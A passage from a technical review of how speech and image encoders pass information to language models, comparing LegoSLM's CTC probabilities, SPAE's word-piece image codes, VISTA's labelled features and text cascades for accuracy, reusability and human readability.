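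The researchers also trained one system on eight languages. Its average error rate was 9.1% with probabilities and 8.8% with hidden vectors from a frozen encoder, compared with 17.8% for the encoder alone. Probabilities gave a lower error rate than hidden vectors in German (5.1% against 6.1%) and a higher one in Polish (12.7% against 11.7%), which had only 104 hours of training speech.

### Swapping the encoder

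For the swap test, the researchers took the Gemma models they had fine-tuned with the English audiobook encoder and connected three other encoders to them without further training. The table gives the WER on the English test set of Multilingual LibriSpeech.

| Training data of the new encoder | Encoder alone | Hidden vectors | Ten transcripts | Probabilities | Probabilities, blank suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
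| Audiobooks in eight languages | 9.5% | 200.0% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Public English datasets | 10.7% | 165.2% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| LibriSpeech | 12.8% | 218.6% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 8.8% |

The hidden-vector column shows results for the system with a trained encoder. The version with a frozen encoder failed just as badly, with error rates from 169% to 196%.

This is a harder test than the change of random seed in 2019, because the encoders had learned from different data. The conditions were still favorable, since all the encoders began as the same pre-trained speech model and had trained on audiobooks. Their common origin makes the failure of the hidden vectors more surprising.

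For two of the three encoders, reusing a Gemma model trained with a different encoder gave a higher error rate than training one for the encoder in question. With the blank suppressed, the Gemma models trained for the eight-language encoder and the public-data encoder both had error rates of 5.7%. The reused Gemma had 6.4% and 7.0%, which is 0.7 and 1.3 points higher. With the LibriSpeech encoder, the reused Gemma had a lower error rate than the one trained for that encoder, 8.8% compared with 10.5%, because it had been trained on far more speech.

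Candidate transcripts were less accurate, but they lost less accuracy when Gemma was reused with a different encoder. On the eight-language encoder's lists, a Gemma trained on them had an error rate of 8.2%, and one trained on another encoder's lists had 8.3%. On the public-data encoder's lists, the rates were 8.3% and 8.6%. Botros and colleagues had seen a much larger loss with lists from a streaming recogniser, and suspected label bias. The smaller loss here fits their suspicion, because these lists came from CTC encoders, which avoid label bias. However, the encoders' common origin may also have made their lists more alike.

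Suppressing the blank helped with two of the new encoders and hurt with the third. The researchers attribute this to differences between LibriSpeech and the larger audiobook collection. Suppression also magnifies small probabilities, though much less than the log-probability input of 2019 did, so we would expect some sensitivity to a change of encoder.

Only the encoder changed in these tests. The researchers had first fine-tuned Gemma for 25,000 steps to accept this kind of input. A new encoder also needs an output layer for Gemma's 256,000 word pieces, so an encoder prepared for Gemma won't fit a language model with a different vocabulary.

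### What is lost when fewer units cross

A person can't read 256,000 probabilities at every step, so it matters how many Gemma uses. The researchers trained some versions that pass only the most likely units, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Other versions leave out the probabilities and join the embeddings of the top units in order of probability. All versions suppress the blank. Each cell gives the WER on Multilingual LibriSpeech, followed by the WER on the harder part of LibriSpeech.

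| Units per step | With probabilities | In order, without probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 / 6.6 | |
| 3 | | 6.2 / 5.9 |
| 5 | | 6.1 / 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 / 5.5 | 6.0 / 7.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 / 5.3 | |
| All | 5.6 / 5.2 | |

On Multilingual LibriSpeech, the full system improves on the encoder by 3.3 points. Using only the top unit at each step gives an improvement of 1.9 points, and using the top ten gives 3.1. The 1.4 points lost with one unit depend on lower-ranked alternatives, which a person reading only the top choice doesn't see.

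Even the one-unit version gives Gemma more than a transcript does, because it keeps the timing and the repetitions. With the blank suppressed, the top unit at many steps is also probably a word piece that a normal CTC reading would have deleted. The single best transcript is the fully readable interface, but Gemma gained nothing over the encoder when using it. Ten named units per step look like a reasonable compromise, since someone investigating a particular error could inspect them and they contain nearly everything Gemma can use.

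The probabilities matter as well as the names. Without them, a longer list helped slightly on recordings like those Gemma had trained on but made results much worse on LibriSpeech, where ten units gave an error rate of 7.5%, higher than the encoder alone. LegoNN's ranked lists had failed in a similar way on parliamentary speech.

### Adjusting the balance between the modules

When an engineer combines modules from different training runs, one may be much better than the other. *LegoSLM* provides a control for this, a temperature τ that divides the encoder's scores before the softmax:

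$$p_t(v) = \frac{\exp\left(z_t(v)/\tau\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(z_t(u)/\tau\right)}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities and one above 1 flattens them. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at τ = 2. Flatter probabilities leave Gemma more room to choose words that fit the sentence.

For the weak LibriSpeech encoder with the strong Gemma, the best temperature was 1.1, which lowered the error rate only from 8.1% to 8.0%. The opposite pairing is more instructive because it resembles upgrading the encoder. It connected the encoder trained on 44,660 hours to a Gemma that had trained only with the LibriSpeech encoder. At the normal temperature, the combination had an error rate of 9.4%, worse than the 8.9% of the new encoder alone. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 reduced the combination's error rate to 8.6%, better than the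 encoder alone.

The transcripts show that as the temperature rises, the output depends less on the speech encoder and more on Gemma. In one recording, a woman prepares "beef tea". At very low temperatures, where Gemma receives little except the encoder's top choice, the system wrote "victorytea". At a temperature of 1.0 it wrote "victory tea", and at 1.5 it wrote "coffee", which makes sense but sounds nothing like the recording. At 10,000 every unit has nearly the same weight, so the input is close to the average of all Gemma's embeddings, whatever the speaker said. Gemma then repeated "the united states of america", and the error rate was about 320%.

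### A vocabulary that Gemma doesn't know

Sharing Gemma's vocabulary is convenient for the language model, but the encoder then has to learn 256,000 outputs, many of them rare in speech. The researchers therefore also trained an encoder with its own vocabulary of 16,384 word pieces. For these, they added a randomly initialized embedding table to Gemma and trained it during fine-tuning.

This encoder was weaker by itself (10.0% against 8.9%), but the complete systems had the same error rates, 5.6% and 5.2% on the two test sets. Gemma's existing embeddings were evidently unnecessary with this much training speech. In this version the language model learns what each index number stands for, much as the receivers of Lego-Features did. Starting from existing embeddings may still help with less data, but the researchers tried the mismatched vocabulary only with the 44,660 hours, and they didn't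 swap its encoder.

### Speech translation

For translation, the encoder still outputs word pieces in the recording's language, and Gemma writes the translation. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma for each of three translation directions on CoVoST 2, a collection of recorded sentences with translations. They used the eight-language encoder, which had been trained only on audiobooks. The table gives BLEU scores.

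| What Gemma receives | French to English | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors, encoder trained too | 11.3 | 9.8 | 15.7 |
| Ten candidate transcripts | 21.5 | 18.7 | 20.3 |
| Probabilities, blank suppressed | 25.8 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Correct transcripts written by people | 36.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 |

Hidden vectors did poorly because the translation data, between 119 and 364 hours, was too little for Gemma to learn an unfamiliar kind of input. One French speaker said that France is a big country and "we are convinced" of it. The hidden-vector system translated this as "France is a conquered country, we are getting rid of it." With an interface of named units, the language model has much less to learn, which may matter more in practice than the ability to exchange encoders.

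After an encoder swap, the advantage of probabilities over transcripts almost disappeared. From English to German, the three new encoders scored 20.9, 22.4 and 18.7 BLEU with probabilities, and 20.9, 22.3 and 18.4 with ten transcripts. The researchers also reported the probability scores at the best temperature for each encoder, a benefit the transcripts lacked. However, they tested the swap only from English to German, the direction in which probabilities had helped least before the swap.

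The score of 22.4 is better than the original encoder's 21.1, so in this case swapping the encoder improved an already trained translator without any retraining. The new encoder's training data included Common Voice, the source of CoVoST 2's recordings.

### Whether later systems leave the language model unchanged

Since late 2025, several groups have passed CTC probabilities or phonemes to language models, but they disagree about whether to alter the language model. Peng and colleagues object in *TASU* that LegoSLM gives up the language model's ability to do many tasks and needs a lot of data. They did not measure this, citing differences in training set-up and problems with convergence. Their system keeps the language model frozen. Without any training on audio, it scored 40.3% on MMSU, a benchmark of spoken language understanding. A hidden-vector system with the same components scored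 36.7%.

The next version, *TASU2* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also kept the language model frozen in its main tests. It replaced the artificial CTC probabilities with those from a network trained to imitate a real encoder. This lowered the error rates on the two parts of LibriSpeech to 3.41% and 8.15%, about as good as training on real CTC output. To adapt the system to medical speech, however, *TASU2* changed the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

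Wang and colleagues measured how much freezing the language model reduces performance. Using the OWSM-CTC encoder and eight languages, they trained one system with Qwen2.5-1.5B frozen and another with it fine-tuned using LoRA.

| System | Eight languages together | French | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 10.08% | 10.17% | 15.09% |
| Frozen language model | 9.93% | 7.82% | 23.55% |
| Language model with LoRA | 8.21% | 6.48% | 13.90% |

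The frozen model brought almost no overall gain and made Polish much worse, while the adapted model improved all eight languages. Wang and colleagues trained the receiving side again when they moved to an encoder based on Whisper, so their success with two encoders does not test whether one can replace the other without retraining.

Phonemes can enter any language model as ordinary characters, which removes the need for a shared vocabulary, but the model still has to learn to turn them into written words. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapted Qwen3-1.7B for this with LoRA matrices totalling about half a billion parameters. Its best interface groups frequent phoneme combinations and marks word boundaries. With eight candidate phoneme strings, the error rates on the two parts of LibriSpeech were 2.78% and 6.75%, against 2.85% and 6.79% for hidden vectors from the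 same encoder. With a single string, which a person could read in full, the rates were slightly higher, at 2.94% and 7.19%.

With 20 hours of transcribed Tatar speech, the error rate was 17.44% using phonemes and 33.58% using hidden vectors. The frozen encoder had learned to recognise phonemes in ten languages, including Tatar, which must have favoured the phoneme interface.

Other designs use named units but also let information bypass them. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) computes the probabilities of the word pieces separately from that of the blank, which in effect suppresses the blank completely. It uses these probabilities to weight an average of the language model Phi-4-mini's embeddings, then adds a transformed copy of the encoder's hidden vector. The system made fewer errors on names and specialist terms than one with an ordinary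 connecting layer (9.17% against 10.09%). But the added vector can carry any information, so a person can't tell from the probabilities what else Phi-4-mini receives. Deng and colleagues also trained the encoder and adapted the language model with LoRA.

In *DirectSpeech2LLM*, Yadav, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) kept Qwen3-4B frozen and trained only the encoder. They computed each unit's CTC score from the distance between the encoder's vector and that unit's embedding in Qwen, so training draws the vector for a spoken "tea" towards Qwen's embedding of "tea". The language model then receives the encoder's vectors, averaged over neighbouring steps with the same label. After training only on English transcription, the system scored 19.97 BLEU on English-to-German translation, about the same as Qwen scored when given the encoder's plain transcripts (19.88).

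The frozen language model performed poorly on such vectors when the encoder had been trained only to match its embeddings. With Qwen, the error rate on the harder part of LibriSpeech was 15.91% at that stage, and it fell to 4.28% after further training with gradients passed back through Qwen. With the language model Phi-3, the error rate after matching alone was 86.48%. An encoder tuned through a language model in this way fits only that model, and none of these later groups appears to have repeated LegoSLM's encoder swap.

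## Describing images in the vocabulary of a frozen language model

A speech encoder can learn from transcripts which word pieces to output, but a photograph has no transcript, so it isn't obvious which words should stand for it or whether words can preserve its shapes and colours. *SPAE* (Semantic Pyramid AutoEncoder; Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) trained an image encoder to describe each picture in a language model's vocabulary, in enough detail for a second network to redraw the picture from the words alone. The language models in this study, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, stayed frozen and never trained on the interface, whereas Gemma needed fine-tuning to accept speech through its own vocabulary.

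### From pixels to words

The encoder turns an image of 128 × 128 pixels into a grid of 16 × 16 vectors. It then quantises them, which means that it replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. Most image autoencoders learn their codebook during training, so its entries have no names. For the PaLM 2 version, Yu and colleagues used the embeddings of 65,000 word pieces from PaLM 2's vocabulary and kept them frozen. For a vector $\mathbf{z}$, the encoder chooses the word piece

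$$k = \arg\min_{v} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{e}_v \rVert^2$$

The encoder outputs its word pieces in six layers of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 256, a total of 597. All the layers select positions from the same grid, so many positions get more than one word piece, and the image decoder uses the average of their embeddings. Each later choice therefore has to correct the error left by earlier ones. If a position already has the word pieces $k_1$ to $k_{l-1}$, the encoder looks for the word piece nearest to

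$$\mathbf{z}_l = \mathbf{z} + \sum_{i=1}^{l-1} (\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{e}_{k_i})$$

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, the encoder's value is 10, and the nearest word piece has the value 8. The next target is then 12, because the average of 8 and 12 is 10. If the word piece nearest to 12 has the value 13, the average of the two word pieces is 10.5, which is closer to 10 than 8 is. The second word piece was chosen to correct the average, so its ordinary meaning may have nothing to do with the picture.

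To counter this, Yu and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that scores how well a text fits an image. They put every word piece in the vocabulary into phrases such as "a photo of ...", scored it against each training image, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 for the worst match to 1 for the best. An additional loss pulls the encoder's vectors towards word pieces that score above a threshold, which falls in steps from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.8 in the fifth. This loss doesn't apply to the sixth layer, which only helps to reconstruct the image.

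CLIP compares each word piece with the whole picture, so the guidance does not push the encoder to put "stove" at the stove's position.

### Classification from a few examples

Yu and colleagues tested the word pieces on mini-ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for learning new categories from a few examples. In a test with lions and vases, for instance, the prompt names the two options, then gives the word pieces for one picture of a lion followed by "lion" and those for one picture of a vase followed by "vase". It ends with the word pieces for a new picture, and the language model must write the correct name.

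They compared SPAE with two earlier systems. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues introduced Frozen, which turns each image into two vectors of the same size as word embeddings. They trained its image encoder on about three million captioned images, passing gradients back through a language model whose weights never changed. The vectors don't have to match any word, and the encoder is trained to work with one particular language model.

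*Language Quantized AutoEncoders* (Liu, Yan and Abbeel, 2023) introduced LQAE, SPAE's direct predecessor, which was built without captions. LQAE replaces each of 256 image patches with the nearest word piece from the vocabulary of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in hidden words. During training, the system hides a large share of these word pieces, passes the rest through the frozen RoBERTa and reconstructs the image from the result.

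The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each average covers seven settings that vary the number of examples and the instructions.

| System | Language model | Input per image | Two categories, one example each | Two categories, average | Five categories, one example each | Five categories, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Its own, 7 billion parameters | 2 vectors | 33.7 | 51.3 | 14.5 | 26.3 |
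| LQAE | GPT-3.5 | 256 word pieces | 35.2 | 54.0 | 15.7 | 29.0 |
| SPAE | GPT-3.5 | 5 word pieces | 77.2 | 69.5 | 63.0 | 53.9 |
| SPAE | PaLM 2 | 21 word pieces | 84.8 | 79.0 | 65.1 | 61.9 |

Scores can fall below the 50% or 20% expected from guessing because the model has to write the name itself and often writes something else. This happens most in the one setting where the prompt doesn't name the options, which lowers all the averages.

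The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, since both systems used GPT-3.5 with the same prompt format. SPAE did much better with 2% as many word pieces. The lead over Frozen is harder to interpret because the language models differ. LQAE averaged 46.6% on two categories, below Frozen, when it used a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, about the size of Frozen's model.

SPAE also used CLIP, which LQAE did not. CLIP had already learned from a huge collection of captioned images which words go with which pictures, and much of SPAE's success may come from that. An obvious control would be to give the language model CLIP's five best-matching words without an autoencoder, but Yu and colleagues report no such test. Another possible advantage is that SPAE had trained on unlabelled pictures of the test categories. When Yu and colleagues removed those categories from the training data,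 the average fell from 79.0% to 75.0%.

Answering questions about pictures was much harder. With one example per category, SPAE got 14.3% right, LQAE 8.5% and Frozen 7.8%.

SPAE helps with reuse because only text passes from the encoder to the language model. The embeddings for the PaLM 2 version came from a small PaLM 2 model, but a larger one did the classification. For GPT-3.5, they came from a separate OpenAI embedding model. The encoder therefore needs no access to the weights of the language model that receives its text. Replacing the encoder should also be easy, because the new one can re-encode the examples in the prompt, but Yu and colleagues didn't try this. Each vocabulary needed its own trained autoencoder. The researchers also expect that some tuning of the language model would improve the results, so keeping it fully frozen probably reduces accuracy.

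### Readability layer by layer

One of the published examples is a photograph of an espresso machine. The few word pieces in the top layers include "presso" and "blender". The third and fourth layers add details, such as "thermo" at the top left, where there is a thermometer, and "stove" at the bottom right. Other word pieces are "pouring", "brew" and the Dutch and Danish words for coffee. Someone with only this list could probably guess the subject, but not what the photograph looks like.

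The next table goes through the code from top to bottom. The CLIP score measures how well the word pieces fit the image, and the accuracy is PaLM 2's when given five categories and one example of each.

| Word pieces used | CLIP score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 52.0% |
| 5 | 0.187 | 64.2% |
| 21 | 0.182 | 65.1% |
| 85 | 0.171 | 58.5% |
| 341 | 0.160 | 46.3% |
| 597 | 0.158 | 35.7% |

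A single word piece is enough for 52% accuracy, and 21 are enough for the best result. With up to 21, a person can read everything the language model receives about an image. In lower layers, the word pieces fit the image less and less. A version with a single layer of 256 word pieces and no guidance from CLIP scored 0.146, and the full code's score is closer to that than to the top layer's.

Both columns are imperfect evidence about meaning. CLIP guided the training and also scored the result, and Yu and colleagues report no human ratings. The fall in accuracy may be partly due to prompt length, since five examples and a query, at 597 word pieces each, total about 3,600.

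A comparison at equal length avoids that second problem. With 256 word pieces in one layer, guidance from CLIP raised accuracy from 19.5%, which is chance level, to 46.2%. Choosing the nearest word embedding is therefore not enough to give a language model useful words. The improvement has two possible explanations. The guidance makes the word pieces fit the picture, but it also makes pictures of the same category share word pieces, which would help a model that only matched lists.

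There is also a trade-off between reconstruction and readability. One part of the training loss compares the original and redrawn images using the internal features of an image classifier. Without that part, the word pieces matched the images better (the CLIP score of the full code rose from 0.158 to 0.199), and accuracy with 21 word pieces rose from 65.1% to 69.5%. But the redrawn images became far worse, with their FID, a measure of how much they differ statistically from real images, rising from 4.4 to 40.5.

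The lower layers still contain information that a language model can use. PaLM 2 wrote made-up captions when it received only five word pieces. Its captions became reasonable at 85, and complex scenes sometimes needed all 597. In the published samples, PaLM 2 guessed at random when it received word pieces from a version with neither guidance nor layers.

### Words as arbitrary codes

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a version of SPAE that encodes a handwritten digit in 37 word pieces, and put 50 encoded digits in PaLM 2's prompt. When they asked for "an image of 1+7", PaLM 2 wrote a list of word pieces that the image decoder turned into an 8. The ordinary meanings of the word pieces can hardly have mattered, since they don't describe where the strokes of an 8 go. PaLM 2 must have worked out the code from the examples.

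Liu and colleagues write that people can't interpret the text LQAE produces for an image, and that a picture of a dog might come out as words about rivers. Their printed samples consist largely of surnames, place names and fragments, yet GPT-3.5 could classify pictures from such text.

The choice of words still had some effect. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary image autoencoder with its own codebook and assigned its entries to RoBERTa's word pieces. Similar pictures still got similar lists, but average accuracy fell from 54.0% to 3.2% with two categories and from 29.0% to zero with five. They conclude that LQAE's text has some language-like structure that GPT-3.5 can use, perhaps in which words occur together. But the 3.2% score also means that GPT-3.5 rarely wrote either of the two names, so the strange text may have stopped it from attempting the task at all. In either case,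 GPT-3.5 could learn something from words whose ordinary meanings did not fit the picture. Using real words at an interface therefore does not guarantee that a person and a model get the same information from them.

*Beyond Text* (2024), a later system, uses separate codebooks for description and visual detail. It encodes the image as a whole with an expanded vocabulary and individual patches with the language model's original vocabulary. A reader can then tell which words are meant to describe the image and which only encode details.

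### Labelled features instead of words

VISTA, the method in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead passes hidden vectors across the interface and is intended to make them easier to interpret.

It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a language model's hidden vector as a sum of a few features from a list of many thousands. Other researchers had already trained such autoencoders on text and labelled the features with short descriptions, for example "terms and concepts related to birds". In VISTA, a frozen image encoder produces a vector for each patch, and a trainable linear layer converts it into an input for a frozen language model. Training minimises the usual loss on captions and answers, $L_{\text{text}}$, plus a penalty for image vectors that the text autoencoder can't reconstruct:

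$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_l(\mathbf{h}_l) - \mathbf{h}_l \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_l$ is an image vector at layer l of the language model, and M is the set of layers with the penalty (the first five in the main experiments).

To measure the penalty's effect, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features at each layer and used another model to check whether at least one of their labels described something in the picture. With the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model Gemma-2-2B, the penalty tripled the average success rate. The criterion is lenient, since two of the three labels can be wrong.

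The effect on performance depended on the models. With DINOv2 as the image encoder, accuracy on GQA, a test of answering questions about images, fell slightly for Gemma-2-2B (43.5% to 42.1%) but rose for the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B (41.0% to 51.6%). With CLIP and Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

Unlike VISTA's interface, SPAE's is a discrete bottleneck, so a reader can list every word piece that the language model receives. VISTA's labels describe only part of each vector, and whatever the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct still reaches the language model. VISTA is also less reusable, because each language model needs its own sparse autoencoder and a newly trained connecting layer, which took about 200 GPU hours for the smaller models.

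### Whether the labels mean the same to the model

VISTA has a more direct test of meaning than SPAE. Kravets and colleagues took 100 photographs, selected the patches covering one object and added the feature for a different object to those patches' vectors. If the label "dog" is right, adding that feature to the patches covering a cat should make the language model describe a dog.

With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the replacement worked in 87 cases, and in 59 of them the description contained no other invented details. Without the training penalty, it worked in only 3. Removing an object by subtracting its feature worked in 96 cases, but about half of the descriptions then included something that wasn't there. After the researchers removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person sitting on it.

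The image encoder mattered greatly. With CLIP, only 11 replacements worked, probably because CLIP doesn't keep information about an object in the patches that show it. The patch that most strongly activated an object's feature was inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2, but only 20% of the time with CLIP.

These interventions are good evidence that the tested features affect the model's answers roughly as their labels suggest. They don't establish that the model uses only those features on unaltered images.

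In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined 15 models that convert images into ordinary hidden vectors, with no penalty like VISTA's. They compared each image vector with the vectors of words in about three million captions, and GPT-5 judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the picture. On average, 68% of the image vectors had a fitting word, compared with 32% when the researchers used the isolated embeddings of the model's vocabulary, as SPAE does. Even before the language model's first layer, the image vectors most resembled words that the model had processed for several layers in the context of a sentence. A single vocabulary entry therefore seems a poor match for what an unrestricted connecting layer learns to produce.

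Nearest neighbours can also mislead. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added that in three of the models, a few text vectors had been the nearest neighbours of most image vectors, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling the vectors fixed this. The researchers did not test whether the words they found affect the models' answers.

Nobody appears to have published an intervention of this kind on SPAE's word pieces, although it would be simple. A researcher could replace the words in the lower layers with synonyms in one run and with unrelated words in another. If the language model relies on the words' ordinary meanings, the synonyms should reduce accuracy much less. The researcher could also rename the whole vocabulary at random, applying the same renaming to the examples and the new picture. If accuracy stayed about the same, the model would be using the words as arbitrary codes.

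## Transcripts as the interface, compared with end-to-end speech language models

LegoSLM's language model needs fine-tuning to accept probabilities, but the plain transcripts used in the older cascades let any recogniser work with any language model without retraining. Transcripts are also the easiest interface to read in full. Reuse can still fail if the receiving model has adapted to patterns in one recogniser's output, as the second-pass decoders had.

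### A transcript as a by-product

A system can write a transcript without using it as its interface. In *Searchable Hidden Intermediates for End-to-End Models of Decomposable Sequence Tasks* (Dalmia, Yan and colleagues, 2021), a speech translator first transcribes Spanish and then writes English. For each position l in the transcript, the recogniser's decoder computes a hidden vector from the encoded speech H and the words so far:

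$$\mathbf{h}_l = \text{Decoder}(H,\, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

An output layer turns this vector into word probabilities, and a search picks the words by keeping the 16 best partial transcripts. The translating half receives the vectors for the chosen transcript, but not the words themselves.

The transcript is still useful because it let the researchers measure the recogniser's errors separately (a WER of 22.6% on telephone calls) and use an outside language model in the search. When they moved the system from telephone calls to sentences read aloud, a language model trained on similar sentences lowered the WER from 46.8% to 36.7% and raised the translation score from 11.8 to 14.4 BLEU, without retraining the translator.

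On the telephone calls, the system scored 52.6 BLEU, compared with 50.7 for a text cascade and 49.5 for an ordinary end-to-end model. But a person who reads the transcript doesn't know what the translator received, because many vectors lead to the same word, and the differences between them can carry information about pronunciation or other likely words. A separately trained translator would presumably fail on these vectors, as the ordinary decoders did on Switchboard.

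A second version, in which the translator also receives the speech encoder's output directly, scored 54.1. The gain came partly from badly transcribed recordings. On recordings with a WER between 40% and 80%, the first version had done worse than the ordinary end-to-end model, probably because each vector depends on the words chosen before it. The direct connection largely fixed this, but it also gave the translator a second source of information that people can't read.

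### Twelve cascades from seven parts

In a true cascade, only text passes from the speech recogniser to the language model. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) combined four recognisers with three language models, all as released by their developers. The table shows the quality of translations from English into other languages, as estimated by xCOMET, a model that scores translations out of 100. The first number in each cell is for FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud, and the second is for YouTube clips with background noise.

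| Recogniser | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 93.2 / 66.2 | 92.9 / 64.9 | 93.2 / 63.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 93.2 / 36.6 | 93.0 / 36.0 | 93.3 / 36.2 |
| Canary | 93.6 / 66.1 | 93.3 / 64.9 | 93.6 / 63.9 |
| OWSM | 91.8 / 53.7 | 91.7 / 52.4 | 91.9 / 52.3 |

None of the twelve pairs failed because the recogniser and language model were incompatible. SeamlessM4T did badly on the YouTube clips with every language model, and even worse when it translated them by itself (26.6), so the recogniser was the problem.

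Papi and colleagues also tested six speech language models, in which an encoder passes hidden vectors to a language model. The two best, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, scored 94.7 and 94.4 on the read sentences and 65.2 and 66.3 on the clips, about the same as the best cascades. The other four scored between 71.0 and 82.2 on the read sentences. Across all 16 test collections, the researchers judged cascades the most reliable, though the newest speech models matched or beat them in some settings.

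### What a transcript omits

Suppose A is a recording, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to some question about it. The mutual information I(A;Y) is the average number of bits by which the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer. The transcript's loss is

$$\Delta I = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

The loss can't be negative, because the recogniser computes T from A and has no other source of information about Y.

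For example, a caller who says "that sounds amazing" may be equally likely to be sincere or sarcastic. If the voice reveals which, the recording provides one bit of information about the caller's sincerity. The transcript loses that bit because the words are the same in both cases. If the question is whether a news report is about sport or politics, the loss is close to zero because the words usually reveal the topic. Recognition errors can add to the loss on either kind of question.

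Real recognisers often leave out background sounds and second voices as well as tone. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) introduces VoxParity, a test made of short phone calls in which the words stay the same and the sound changes. In one, a customer agrees to a disconnection while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Whisper's transcripts omitted 11 of 13 such background sounds and 35 of 36 second voices.

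ΔI describes what an ideal receiver would lose by getting only the transcript instead of the recording. A real speech model gets the recording but may not use the information missing from the transcript. If it doesn't, it will behave like a cascade.

### Comparing answers one by one

A 2026 study of cascade equivalence tested how far this is true for four speech models (Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini) on six tasks. Four tasks depend mainly on the words: naming the topic of a news item, judging whether a review is positive, and answering commonsense and general-knowledge questions. The other two, recognising emotion and sarcasm in dialogue, depend partly on the speaker's voice.

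A speech model can beat a cascade just because it contains a better language model, so the study compared speech models with cascades that used the same language model. For example, it compared Ultravox, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B, with a cascade of Whisper and the same Llama model.

Equal accuracy would not show that two systems behave alike, since they could fail on different examples. The study therefore compared their answers to each example, using Cohen's kappa. With $p_o$ for the share of examples on which two systems agree and $p_e$ for the share expected by chance, given how often each system uses each answer,

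$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two systems each call half of all reviews positive, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Ultravox and its cascade had kappas of 0.93 (for news topics), 0.78 and 0.75 on tasks for which the words are enough. Two accurate systems will often agree because both are right. Ultravox named the correct news topic, out of four, about 87% of the time. If the cascade were equally accurate but made its mistakes independently, kappa would be about 0.68. The measured 0.93 is much higher, so the two systems largely fail on the same items. Some of that overlap would occur between any two systems, because some news items are hard to classify.

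Qwen2-Audio's outputs agreed less with those of its own cascade, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.85, so not all speech models behave like cascades.

### Looking for words inside the model

Similar answers could still come from different processes. To find out whether Ultravox forms something like a transcript internally, the study used the logit lens, a way of translating hidden vectors into words. A language model normally turns only its last layer's vector into word probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final step to the vector $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}$ from an earlier layer:

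$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_{\text{out}}\, \text{Norm}\left(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_{\text{out}}$ contains its output weights. The method requires no training, so it can't learn to find words that the model doesn't represent in this form.

Almost none of the word pieces decoded at speech positions from Ultravox's first 16 layers occurred in the correct transcript, but 34% did by layer 31. One recording mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", and the decoded text included "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, and the decoded text was fragmentary and mixed several languages.

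Transcribed words appear even inside models that nobody trained to transcribe. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examines models trained to continue sequences that mix words written as text with words encoded as numbered speech units. In a model based on Llama 3.2, the correct word was among the ten most likely at some layer for 62% of spoken words. The words often formed gradually, with "kingdom" first appearing as "king" and "white" as "why". The figure was below 6% in similar models that were trained without mixed sequences, or that started from random weights instead of a trained language model.

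Sternberg and colleagues point out that a word can be decodable without the model using it. The cascade equivalence study addressed this with two further tests.

### Giving the internal text to a second model

In the first test, a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B received the text decoded from layer 31 of Ultravox, along with the same question. The table shows how well its answers matched Ultravox's. The kappas for the Whisper cascade differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

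| Task | Ultravox's accuracy | Accuracy from internal text | Kappa, Whisper cascade and Ultravox | Kappa, internal text and Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 86.7% | 88.1% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Sentiment | 84.2% | 51.3% | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Emotion | 42.1% | 22.4% | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The garbled internal text worked as well as a proper transcript for identifying news topics. A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to reveal the topic. The internal text was no better than guessing for sentiment, which can depend on a single "not" that is easily lost.

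The success on news shows that the decoded words contain enough information to produce the same answers, but it doesn't prove that Ultravox relies on them. The failures don't prove that Ultravox works without internal text on those tasks, because the logit lens may miss words that later steps can still use.

The decoded text is also a poor substitute for a readable interface. It has about a third of the words right, and a person reading it can't tell what else the model is using. In a cascade, the transcript may be wrong, but a person can read exactly the text that the language model receives.

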